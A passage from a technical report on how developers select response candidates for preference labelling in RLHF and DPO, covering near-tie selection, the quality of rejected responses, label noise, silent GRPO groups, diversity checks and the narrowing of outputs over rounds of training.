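They prove that the near-tie rule can save many labels. In their example, there are $d$ unrelated pairs, and all but one have a reward difference of 1. The last has a small difference $\epsilon$. A standard method that reduces the largest margin first keeps labelling all the pairs until it has settled the hardest, which takes on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels. The near-tie rule stops labelling each easy pair once its order is clear, so it needs on the order of $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With ten pairs and a smallest difference of 0.1, the standard method needs 1,000 labels and the near-tie rule needs 110, ignoring constants and logarithms.

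Zhao and Jun tested the rule on human comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Each prompt came with only two responses, so the rule could select which prompts to have labelled but not which responses to compare. They trained only a final scoring layer on top of a frozen 2-billion-parameter model. Averaged over 50 runs, reward models trained with their rule predicted unseen preferences more accurately than those trained with random selection or four other methods. They also picked better responses from sets of eight, as scored by two larger reward models, although some of the differences could be due to chance.

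The smallest-gap rule did worse because early in training the estimates are too rough to show which pairs are close. It eventually caught up on the human data, but on artificial data it finished far behind every other method. In the artificial data, 40 of the 100 pairs had small gaps and all depended on nearly the same combination of features, so the labels the rule selected gave little information about other combinations. Taking the margin into account avoids this.

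The order of a near-tie may not be worth knowing. When two responses differ in reward by 0.1, the better one wins 52.5% of the time, and distinguishing this reliably from an even split would take about 1,500 labels. Getting the order wrong would affect users very little. Zhao and Jun count every wrongly ordered pair equally, and argue that a reward model should rank all the responses to a prompt, not just identify the best. That is reasonable if the reward model will later score responses from a much-improved policy, since most of those will be close in quality. But they did not train a policy, and they leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves one.

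The three studies therefore recommend different things partly because they set different tasks:

| | *ActiveUltraFeedback* | Oh and colleagues | Zhao and Jun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Better policy and better reward model | Better policy | Every pair in the right order |
| Candidates | One response from each of 30 models | Several from the current policy | Two existing responses per prompt |
| Labels from | A judge model | Reward models and judge models | People |
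| What they trained | An 8-billion-parameter model | Policies of up to 7 billion parameters | A scoring layer on a frozen model |
| Result | Wide gaps best for DPO | No reliable gain over random pairs | Unsettled near-ties best |

Whether the labels come from people or a judge model matters because people disagree. A near-tie between a response that suggests an exercise and one that offers reassurance may reflect a real division among users, and human raters' choices can show how large each group is. A single judge model provides only one set of preferences, which may result from a quirk such as a bias toward lists.

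### How bad the rejected response should be

Seeking wide gaps helps only up to a point when all the responses come from one policy. Xiao and colleagues found that pairing the best response with the worst stopped helping as they drew more samples, so they looked for a better way to choose pairs. They drew 200 responses per prompt and picked seven: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They trained four models on each of the 21 possible kinds of pair, which produced 84 policies.

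Training usually worked best when the rejected response scored two standard deviations below the mean and the chosen response scored either two standard deviations above the mean or highest of all. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2% with responses two standard deviations above and below the mean, about three points more than with the best and worst responses. Narrow gaps worked much worse, with a win rate of 34.6% when the responses were two and one standard deviations above the mean.

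Of the six kinds of pairs that Xiao and colleagues tracked, pairs of the best and worst responses produced the lowest training loss but not the best policy, which they interpret as a sign of overfitting. The worst of 200 responses often has a glaring fault that the policy rarely commits. The policy may lower its loss by learning to avoid that fault, and so learn less about the ordinary weaknesses in its answers.

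Their recipe for larger sets pairs the best response with the lowest-scoring of five random ones. The lowest of five is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so the exact position of the lower-scoring response doesn't seem critical. With 400 samples per prompt, this recipe gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for the best and worst of 400. But other researchers had already reported 48.2% for the same model using the best and worst of five. Avoiding the extreme bottom of a large set therefore prevents a drop in win rate, but the 395 extra samples add only about one point over using five.

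Pairing the best response with the worst didn't have this problem in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. The worst was chosen from 30 responses by different models, so it was often a typical answer from a weak model rather than an unusual failure by a good one.

### The weight of the chosen response

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* argues that the chosen response matters more than the rejected one. Its main result describes the policy that DPO would reach with unlimited data, if chosen and rejected responses were drawn independently:

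$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_w$ is the probability that a response $y$ appears as the chosen response to prompt $x$, and $\pi_l$ is the probability that it appears as the rejected one. DPO makes a response more probable if it appears more often as the chosen response than as the rejected one.

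Suppose the starting model gives practice advice 80% of the time, an exercise 10%, a broken-off answer 5% and a rude answer 5%. The chosen responses are 48% practice advice, 50% exercises, 1% broken-off answers and 1% rude answers. The rejected responses are 50% practice advice, 10% exercises, 35% broken-off answers and 5% rude answers. With $\beta = 1$ to keep the numbers simple, the trained policy gives an exercise 39% of the time. If the rejected set instead contains 35% rude answers and 5% broken-off ones, the policy still gives an exercise 39% of the time. The rates of broken-off and rude answers swap, but both stay below 1%. Which kind of bad response the developer rejects makes little difference here because the chosen set contains so few of either.

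The experiments supported this. Performance changed little when the researchers varied only the quality of the rejected responses, but it rose consistently when they improved only the chosen ones. It also rose when they improved both and kept the quality gap constant.

The formula also explains why double Thompson sampling produced a much worse policy than DeltaUCB, even though its chosen responses scored higher. If the chosen and rejected responses have nearly the same distribution, the ratio is close to 1 everywhere and training barely changes the policy. The rejected response therefore has to be clearly worse than the chosen one. Once it is, improving the chosen response helps more than making the rejected one even worse.

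The paper also proves that DPO can't raise the probability of a good response if that response could not have appeared in the data. This holds only if the probabilities of different responses can change independently. In a real network, training on one response will also make similar responses more likely. Even so, no selection rule can make up for a kind of response that is missing from the candidate set.

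### Which rule to use

For DPO on the policy's own responses, pairing the best and worst of about five responses is a good default, and the recipe from Xiao and colleagues suits larger sets. If the candidates come from many models and labels are expensive, DeltaUCB is worth the extra work, provided the pool includes some weak models.

A separate reward model needs more variety in its comparisons, because it will have to judge both obvious and close cases. Random pairs are a strong baseline, and adding some pairs with a wide gap in quality may help. A developer who employs human raters can have a judge model label the obvious pairs and give people the unsettled near-ties, where their opinions are most likely to add information. Setting aside some randomly chosen pairs for testing is also wise, because accuracy on pairs selected for being easy or hard is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary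 ones.

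## What goes wrong when the candidates are too alike, and how to detect it

Careful selection can't help when every candidate gives the same advice. Raters never see the missing options, and narrow candidate sets also weaken the labels, the reward model and the training of the policy. Some of this damage is easy to overlook. For example, a reward model trained on narrow sets can do well on a test made up of equally narrow sets.

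### Labels on near-ties are mostly noise

Near-ties take many labels to settle, about 1,500 in the earlier example of two responses that differ in reward by 0.1. To see where such numbers come from, suppose a developer collects $n$ labels on one pair. The share of wins has a standard error of about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, and it has to lie 1.96 standard errors from 50% to pass the usual test for a real difference. If the better response wins with probability $p$, this takes

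$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

| Difference in reward | Better response wins | Labels needed | Wrong labels per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1,540 | 475 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 64 | 378 |
| 1.0 | 73.1% | 18 | 269 |

With these label counts, the test detects a real difference only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many labels.

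Developers usually collect one label per pair, so nearly half their labels on near-ties favour the worse response. Random errors like these mostly cancel out across a large dataset, but the developers have paid for labels that contain very little information.

The visible sign is a reward model that barely beats chance on new comparisons. Meta's raters for *Llama 2* (2023) recorded how much better the preferred response was, and the team tested its reward models separately on each level:

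| Rater's verdict | Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs | Safety model, safety pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

The raters also agreed with one another less often on similar responses. A reward model with 55% accuracy is therefore not necessarily bad. If raters prefer the better response 55% of the time, even a perfect reward model will match only 55% of the labels. A developer should check how often two raters agree on the same pairs before collecting more data or training a larger reward model.

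### Raters without a preference still have to choose

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a rater has a preference, however slight. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this using sixty years of research on surveys and decisions. People often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, and when asked again months later, their answers can be close to random. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes and distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations stand out.

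They found signs of both in PRISM, where some people scored the same exchange more than once. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to an exchange in which the user wrote "Hello" and the model offered to help. Among 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges, with both exchanges in each pair scored by the same person, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs.

The researchers then classified 44 cases in which the exchanges were identical but the scores differed by at least 15 points. They counted 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. The split depends partly on their definitions, because they count an inconsistent score as a non-attitude when the content offers no basis for a preference.

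This is indirect evidence about narrow sets. People in PRISM scored single responses, and some of the inconsistency may come from the difficulty of using a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. When four answers all recommend practice, none is clearly better, so invented preferences should be more common, but the study did not test forced choices between near-identical responses.

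When raters have no preference, picking at random only adds noise, but a habit such as favouring the longer answer adds bias. If raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a reward model trained on their choices will score the longer one higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41. That is four times the reward difference in the near-tie above.

A developer can detect both problems by showing raters some pairs twice, a few days apart, with the order of the responses reversed. If people repeat their own choices but disagree with one another, their tastes probably differ, and the labels are worth keeping. If they often contradict themselves, they probably have no real preference. But a rater with a fixed habit, such as choosing the longer response, can also be consistent, so the developer should check whether length predicts the choices.

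Raters should also be able to say that there is no real difference between candidates. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding a "don't know" option dramatically changed the pattern of answers.

### Using the strength of a preference

Another approach is to give weak preferences less influence on the reward model. Llama 2's raters stated how strong each preference was, which takes extra effort. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) instead infers strength from signals such as how long each choice took, because people tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference.

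One method sorts each rater's comparisons separately, from fastest to slowest, so that differences in reading speed between raters don't distort the results. It then trains the reward model to score the preferred response higher in every pair, with larger gaps for faster choices.

On artificial data with simulated response times, the method matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training using 61% to 83% as many comparisons. The language-model experiments used agreement between raters as the signal instead, so they don't show how well real response times would work. Response times also depend on how long and difficult the texts are. If every pair in a dataset is a near-tie, ranking the pairs by strength of preference will mostly reflect noise.

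### The reward model has to extrapolate

If all the comparisons are between answers that recommend practice, no label shows how much people value a recording exercise. The reward model will still score the exercise, but it will use features that did vary in the training pairs, such as length or an encouraging tone, which may have little to do with whether the exercise is useful. This becomes a problem when the policy changes during training or when best-of-n sampling produces a rare kind of answer.

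Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, provide some evidence on this. They trained reward models on different mixtures of response pairs from two sources. For some prompts, both responses came from a single policy with 2.8 billion parameters, and for the rest, they came from UltraFeedback's pool of models. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, labelled all the pairs and stood in for people's true preferences.

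| Prompts with pairs from the policy | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

The reward model trained only on the policy's responses was 13 percentage points less accurate on UltraFeedback than the one trained only on UltraFeedback. Using outside pairs for a quarter of the prompts recovered ten of those points and lowered accuracy on the policy's own responses by 0.4 points. The experiment varied the source of the responses but did not measure how alike they were, so variety may not explain the whole effect. Leaving out the policy's own pairs entirely also did harm, reducing accuracy on its responses to 58.7%.

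Held-out pairs from the same source can't reveal this failure, so the test set should include pairs generated by another model or by asking for contrasting answers. Training several reward models on the same data with different random seeds also helps. If their scores for some kind of response vary widely, the training data probably contains little information about that kind. Agreement is less informative, since a gap in the data can cause the same error in all of them.

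### Groups without a learning signal

When the candidates all receive the same reward, reinforcement learning may have nothing to work with. GRPO compares a group of responses by giving each one an advantage, which determines how far training raises or lowers its probability:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $R_i$ is the response's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. On maths problems, a program typically gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answers are all correct or all wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero.

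Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call these groups silent. If the policy answers correctly with probability $p$, a group of $G$ responses is silent with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

When a model's success rate on a problem is 95%, 66% of groups of eight answers are all correct and provide no training signal. Fewer than 1% of groups lack a signal when the success rate is 50%. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would lack a signal across 215,608 maths problems with recorded success rates.

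They also prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the size of the update is proportional to $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, where $k$ is the number of correct answers and $G$ is the group size. In a group of eight, the expression equals 0.50 with four correct answers, 0.33 with one or seven, and zero with none or eight. Because the update depends on variety in reward, eight quite different correct solutions still produce no update.

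Average accuracy doesn't reliably show how many groups will give no training signal because their answers are all right or all wrong. A policy that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has an accuracy of 50%, but none of its groups give a signal. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) compared two models before reinforcement learning, one trained on varied solutions and the other on similar ones. With eight answers per problem, the first model gave both right and wrong answers on 54.7% of problems and the second on 46.9%, even though the first was slightly less accurate on average. But the test had only 64 problems, so the difference is only five problems.

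### Dynamic sampling

*DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system for reasoning models, introduced a remedy called dynamic sampling. The system keeps generating groups of answers for new prompts, discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and starts the update once the batch is full. Without this step, the number of useful prompts per batch falls during training because the policy answers more prompts correctly on every attempt. With it, the policy reached the same performance sooner, but the system has to generate more answers. If 44% of groups are discarded, filling a batch takes about 1.8 times as many groups.

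Dynamic sampling removes groups whose responses all receive the same reward, but it doesn't make any prompt more informative. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that it therefore concentrates training on problems of medium difficulty, and proposes sampling more responses to the hard ones instead. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, a group of eight responses has a 34% chance of including a correct answer, and a group of 32 has an 81% chance.

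*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) makes a different objection, that dynamic sampling teaches the policy to avoid its wrong answers more than to repeat rare correct ones. At a 5% success rate, nearly every correct answer shares its group with a wrong one, so keeping only groups that contain both hardly changes the average advantage of correct answers. Only 30% of wrong answers share a group with a correct one, so their average penalty becomes about 3.3 times as large. This may matter less than it seems, because the advantages within a group sum to zero with or without filtering, and the discarded groups contributed nothing anyway.

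### Small differences in a reward model's scores

Reward models rarely give two different texts exactly the same score, so almost every group in RLHF produces some update. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which can turn tiny differences into full-sized updates. Scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 produce the same advantages (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34) as scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the candidates are near-duplicates, the small differences in score are probably errors in the reward model, and the policy learns from them as if they were large differences in quality. Dr. GRPO, a variant that omits the division, makes the update for the first group 100 times smaller than for the second.

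Without the division, candidates that are too alike slow learning. Razin and colleagues prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the reward model's scores among the policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. If the variance falls to a thousandth of its value, this minimum time becomes ten times longer. The result holds even for a reward model that ranks every pair correctly.

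They showed this by compressing ArmoRM's scores, which moved the scores closer together without changing how the responses ranked. A policy trained on the compressed scores improved much more slowly than policies trained on less accurate reward models whose scores were more spread out. Across six reward models, the variance of the scores correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass over the data, while accuracy on the policy's responses correlated at −0.28. The exact correlations aren't reliable, because there were only six reward models and one was built to demonstrate the effect. In longer training, accuracy mattered more, because a policy trained on an inaccurate reward model could stop improving or get worse.

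Low variance in reward scores can mean that the responses are alike or that the reward model gives similar scores to different responses. A developer has to read some of the responses to find out which.

### Checks for narrow sets

No single measure detects all these problems, but most of the following checks are cheap:

| Check | How to measure it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate rate | Share of pairs with mostly the same wording | The same advice in different words |
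| Embedding similarity | Average similarity in meaning across pairs | Differences in specific advice, length and layout |
| Distinct ideas | Sort the responses by main idea and count the groups | Whether any of the ideas is good |
| Coverage | Write a list of expected kinds of answer in advance and count how many appear | Good answers that nobody thought to list |
| Reward spread | Standard deviation of the reward model's scores | Differences that the reward model ignores |
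| Tie rate | Share of comparisons where raters see no real difference | Whether tied responses are alike or equally good in different ways |
| Repeat agreement | Share of repeated comparisons where a rater makes the same choice | Consistent habits, such as favouring length |

Embedding similarity is the most popular of these measures and the easiest to misread. Jiang and colleagues treated scores above 0.8 as a sign that models were converging on the same answers. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured how similar two responses to the same prompt are when their ideas differ. They sorted Jiang and colleagues' responses by idea, once with a language model and once with a clustering algorithm. Pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 or 0.72, depending on the method, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.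 Pairs that weren't selected for having different ideas exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the convergence is real but smaller than the original comparison suggested.

A fixed threshold of 0.8 is therefore unreliable. A better baseline can be made by writing a few answers with deliberately different ideas for some of the prompts and measuring their similarity with the same embedding model.

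Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked people to rate the similarity of 90 pairs of responses, with three raters per pair. Embedding similarity correlated at 0.42 with ratings of similarity in meaning. Matching the responses sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation to 0.61, but neither method is accurate enough to replace reading a sample of responses. Embedding similarity correlated at only 0.14 with ratings of similarity in form, which could be due to chance. Those ratings correlated more strongly with whether both responses used lists (0.59) and with similarity in length (0.41), so a developer who cares about style would do better to measure these features directly.

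### Counting ideas

A simple count gives a rare idea as much weight as a common one. The effective number of ideas corrects for this by using the share $p_i$ of responses that express each idea:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

The effective number equals the simple count when the ideas are equally common. The earlier policy that recommends practice 70% of the time gives six kinds of answer, but its effective number is only 2.7.

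It also helps to report the share of responses that contain the most common idea. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 metaphors about time that Jiang and colleagues had collected. Of these, 90% contained a river and only 3% contained anything related to weaving, the second of the two main clusters mentioned earlier. The remaining variety came from many rare metaphors. This is encouraging for developers, because a model that occasionally gives other answers may give them more often with a different prompt.

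Measures based on embeddings can also rise without a clear increase in the number of ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one such measure more than tripled, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. However, the labelling model couldn't assign a clear idea to many of the stranger metaphors, so the count may have missed some of the change.

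### Auditing two sets of answers

The two sets of public-speaking answers from the start of the report show how the checks work together. Suppose the developer's list of expected answers contains practice, an exercise, reassurance, a quick tip and a plan. Suppose the reward model scores the four answers about practice at 1.8, 1.9, 1.9 and 2.0, and the contrasting answers keep their earlier scores (2.0 for the plan, 1.6 for the exercise, 1.4 for the reassurance and 0.2 for the tip).

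| Check | Four answers about practice | Four contrasting answers |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate pairs | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Distinct ideas | 1 | 4 |
| Coverage of the list | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Reward spread | 0.07 | 0.67 |
| Expected repeat agreement | 50% | 61% |

The near-duplicate check does not flag the narrow set, because no two of its answers share two consecutive words. Embedding similarity would probably be higher for the answers about practice, but both sets could score above 0.7. Average reward would be misleading, because it is higher for the narrow set (1.9) than for the contrasting set (1.3). Counting ideas and checking coverage both reveal the problem, and the coverage check also shows that the contrasting set lacks the policy's usual advice to practise.

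The last row assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and that a rater's second choice is independent of the first. If a response wins with probability $p$, the rater then makes the same choice twice with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Real raters would probably repeat their choices more often on the contrasting set, because the formula models a lasting preference for exercises or plans as chance. Distinguishing 61% from 50% would take about 80 repeated comparisons, so this check suits a whole dataset better than a single prompt.

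One narrow set is also weak evidence about the policy. If the policy recommends practice 70% of the time, 24% of sets of four will recommend only practice. A useful audit covers a few dozen prompts and reports how often the sets are narrow.

### When one answer is enough, and when variety isn't

Four answers of "Canberra" to the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" will fail nearly every check in the table, but the set isn't missing anything. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly argue that people would often complete "as busy as a" with the same word, so identical answers from two models don't prove that anything is wrong. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

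The coverage list helps here, since a factual question has only one entry. In less clear cases, a developer can add a different kind of response, either written by hand or produced by a request for contrasting answers, and have raters compare it with the best of the original set. If some raters prefer the new response, the set was too narrow, but if none do, the prompt may have only one good kind of answer. The test needs enough raters to detect a minority preference. If one person in five would prefer the new response, there is an 11% chance that all of ten raters will reject it, and a 4% chance that all of 14 will.

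A set of candidates can also pass the checks for variety and still be useless. For example, four answers to a question about public speaking might be an invented statistic, a plan that breaks off, an insult and advice about buying a microphone. They contain four different ideas, their scores may be far apart, and raters will probably agree on which is the least bad. Only checking the set against the written list of expected answers reveals the problem, because none of those answers appears in usable form.

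| | Narrow set | One good kind of answer | Varied but poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct ideas | Few | Few | Many |
| Coverage of the list | Low | Complete | Low |
| Good response of a new kind | Sometimes wins | Loses | Usually wins |
| Best candidate is good enough to send | Often | Yes | No |

Checking for the problem in the last row requires an absolute judgement, which comparisons don't provide. Raters can answer one extra question about the winner, or a judge model can apply a minimum score, as in the recipe for LLM-jp-4. When few winners pass, raising the temperature or asking for more contrast will probably make the problem worse. Lowering the temperature or using a stronger source model is more likely to help.

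## How training makes later candidates more alike, and what counteracts it

When developers collect preferences in rounds, the policy trained in one round generates the candidates for the next. If training has made some kind of answer rare, raters seldom see it, and once the policy stops producing it, they can't choose it at all. Such answers then stay rare or absent in later rounds, even if many people would still prefer them.

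### Three rounds with two kinds of answer

Suppose the policy answers the public-speaking question with an exercise half the time and reassurance half the time, and 80% of people prefer the exercise. In each round, raters compare pairs of the policy's answers, and the developers train the policy to the optimum on the results. The penalty for drifting from the policy that began the round has a weight $\beta$ of 1, much heavier than usual. The odds of an exercise then quadruple every round, because people prefer exercises by four to one.

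| Stage | Exercise | Reassurance | Pairs with one of each | Sets of four with any reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% | 50% | 94% |
| After round 1 | 80% | 20% | 32% | 59% |
| After round 2 | 94% | 6% | 11% | 22% |
| After round 3 | 98.5% | 1.5% | 3% | 6% |

People's tastes stay the same throughout. The policy matches them exactly after one round and overshoots in the next two. Fewer pairs also provide evidence about this preference, because only pairs with one response of each kind can do so. Of 1,000 pairs, 500 are mixed in this way in the first round, and only 30 would be in a fourth. If tastes then reversed, the policy would need three more rounds just to return to an even split.

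Measuring the penalty from the original policy in every round stops this compounding. The optimum then stays at 80% as long as the reward estimates remain accurate. Retaining the comparisons from earlier rounds helps keep them accurate.

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides some experimental evidence for the loop. Training a model with DPO to invent fictional people narrowed its output more when the model kept generating new training responses than when the responses came from a fixed batch. But the task had only one prompt, so the size of the difference may not carry over to ordinary preference data.

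### How a majority becomes a near-certainty

For a single prompt, RLHF maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise the total. The derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$, which is $r(y) - \beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) - \beta$, must therefore be the same for every response. Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

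$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Training multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, which statisticians call exponential tilting.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, an 80/20 split of preferences means a reward difference of $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.39. With $\beta = 1$, the odds between the two answers change by a factor of $e^{1.39}$, or 4. With $\beta = 0.1$, they change by a factor of $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, so the policy would give the exercise 99.9999% of the time after a single round.

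Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove this result for RLHF and DPO and report that developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. If the two answers start out equally common, the majority's choice ends up with these shares:

| People who prefer it | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
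| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% |

Training usually stops well short of the optimum, so real policies narrow less than the optimal policy would. But they still narrow, and a reward model that gives each response a single score can't represent a minority with different preferences.

### Why the penalty doesn't prevent this

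The penalty does limit narrowing, as early RLHF projects intended, because without it the optimum would put all the probability on the highest-scoring response. The trouble is that a single weight controls two things. The KL divergence splits into

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - H(\pi)$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more responses. The cross-entropy $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is higher when the policy gives responses that the starting model finds improbable. Raising $\beta$ strengthens the reward for variety but also keeps the policy closer to the starting model, which training is supposed to improve.

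Suppose a complete plan and a broken-off plan start out equally common, and people prefer the complete one 95% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy would still break off in 5% of its answers. With $\beta = 0.1$, it would almost never break off, but it would also almost never give reassurance to the 20% who want it.

Variety can also shrink during training among answers that are equally good. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simplified policy and show that the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of outcomes $i$ and $j$ changes at the rate

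$$p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where $p$ is an outcome's current probability and $a$ is its reward minus the average reward. Say that exercises make up 45% of answers, reassurance 35% and useless answers 20%, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.8, so both good kinds have an advantage of 0.2. The rates are 0.09 for exercises and 0.07 for reassurance, and exercises pull ahead only because they were more common to begin with.

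As the useless answers disappear, both advantages shrink towards zero and the drift slows down. With a KL penalty, the optimum also keeps equally rewarded answers in their starting proportions. Sinha and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the resulting collapse inevitable. They propose dividing each reward by how often that outcome appears in the group of samples, which makes rare good outcomes count for more. On a small grid task with four equally good destinations, ordinary GRPO settled on one of them, while the corrected version reached all four. Applying this correction to advice would require sorting the answers by kind before scoring them.

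### A taste for typical text

Raters' own habits may add to the narrowing. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, who introduced verbalized sampling, argue that people prefer familiar text because it is easier to process. They model the reward as

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is now a base model (one that has had no post-training) and $\alpha$ is the strength of the preference for typical text. If training also starts from that model, the formula for the optimum gives

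$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

An exponent above 1 makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer, even when their true quality is equal. For example, if exercises and advice to practise are equally useful but the advice is more familiar, the advice becomes more common and the exercises become rarer.

To test for this preference, the team used HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each response separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measured how typical each response was by its per-token probability under two large base models. A response one standard deviation more typical than the other was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to have the higher helpfulness rating than a response one standard deviation less typical. With the first model,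 the odds that a response one standard deviation more typical would be rated more helpful were 1.42 to 1. That is a mild preference, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the optimum raises these odds to the tenth power, or 33 to 1.

The evidence is only a correlation, and the test controlled for nothing except correctness. Raters could be rewarding typical text because it may be clearer or better organised. The paper's broader check provides weaker evidence. Across four preference datasets and five base models, the base model gave the preferred response the higher probability 52% to 62% of the time, and some preferences came from GPT-4 instead of people. The researchers also didn't train a model on data without the bias, so it isn't known how much of the narrowing the bias causes.

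The estimate of 0.57 also can't be used directly in the formula, because it is for the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula applies $\alpha$ to the log-probability of the whole response. For a 200-token response, the matching value is about 0.003, which gives an exponent of 1.03 at $\beta = 0.1$. Using 0.57 would give 6.7 and greatly exaggerate the effect.

### Which stage of training does it

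*Understanding the effects of RLHF on LLM generalisation and diversity* (Kirk and colleagues, 2024) was an influential early study of how RLHF affects the variety of responses. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), the study found that RLHF reduced variety in summaries, both among responses to one prompt and across prompts, but made no meaningful difference to variety in instruction following.

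*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* separates the stages more finely. It uses Olmo 3, a family of open models with a published checkpoint after each stage. The researchers drew 16 responses per prompt from 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, and measured variety in meaning as the average distance between embeddings. These are the changes as a share of the base model's variety:

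| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7% | 93% |

The Think version reasons before answering, which it learned from the outputs of just two models. This fine-tuning removed most of the variety in its responses, leaving little for DPO to remove. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and then learned from a broader mixture of sources, which restored about 40% of the variety Think had lost. DPO then removed much of that gain.

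None of these stages trained on human comparisons. Many of the DPO pairs matched a large model's response with a small one's, a GPT model judged some of the others, and the reinforcement learning used rewards that a program could check. The results therefore describe common post-training practice well, but they don't isolate the effect of human preferences.

Some of the lost variety consisted of errors, so the researchers also measured variety among correct responses alone. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, and on maths problems 57% to 64% did. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% remained, so nearly all of that loss came from wrong code disappearing. The same calculation isn't possible for advice or values, where the loss is harder to excuse. Think lost 78% of its variety on the PRISM prompts.

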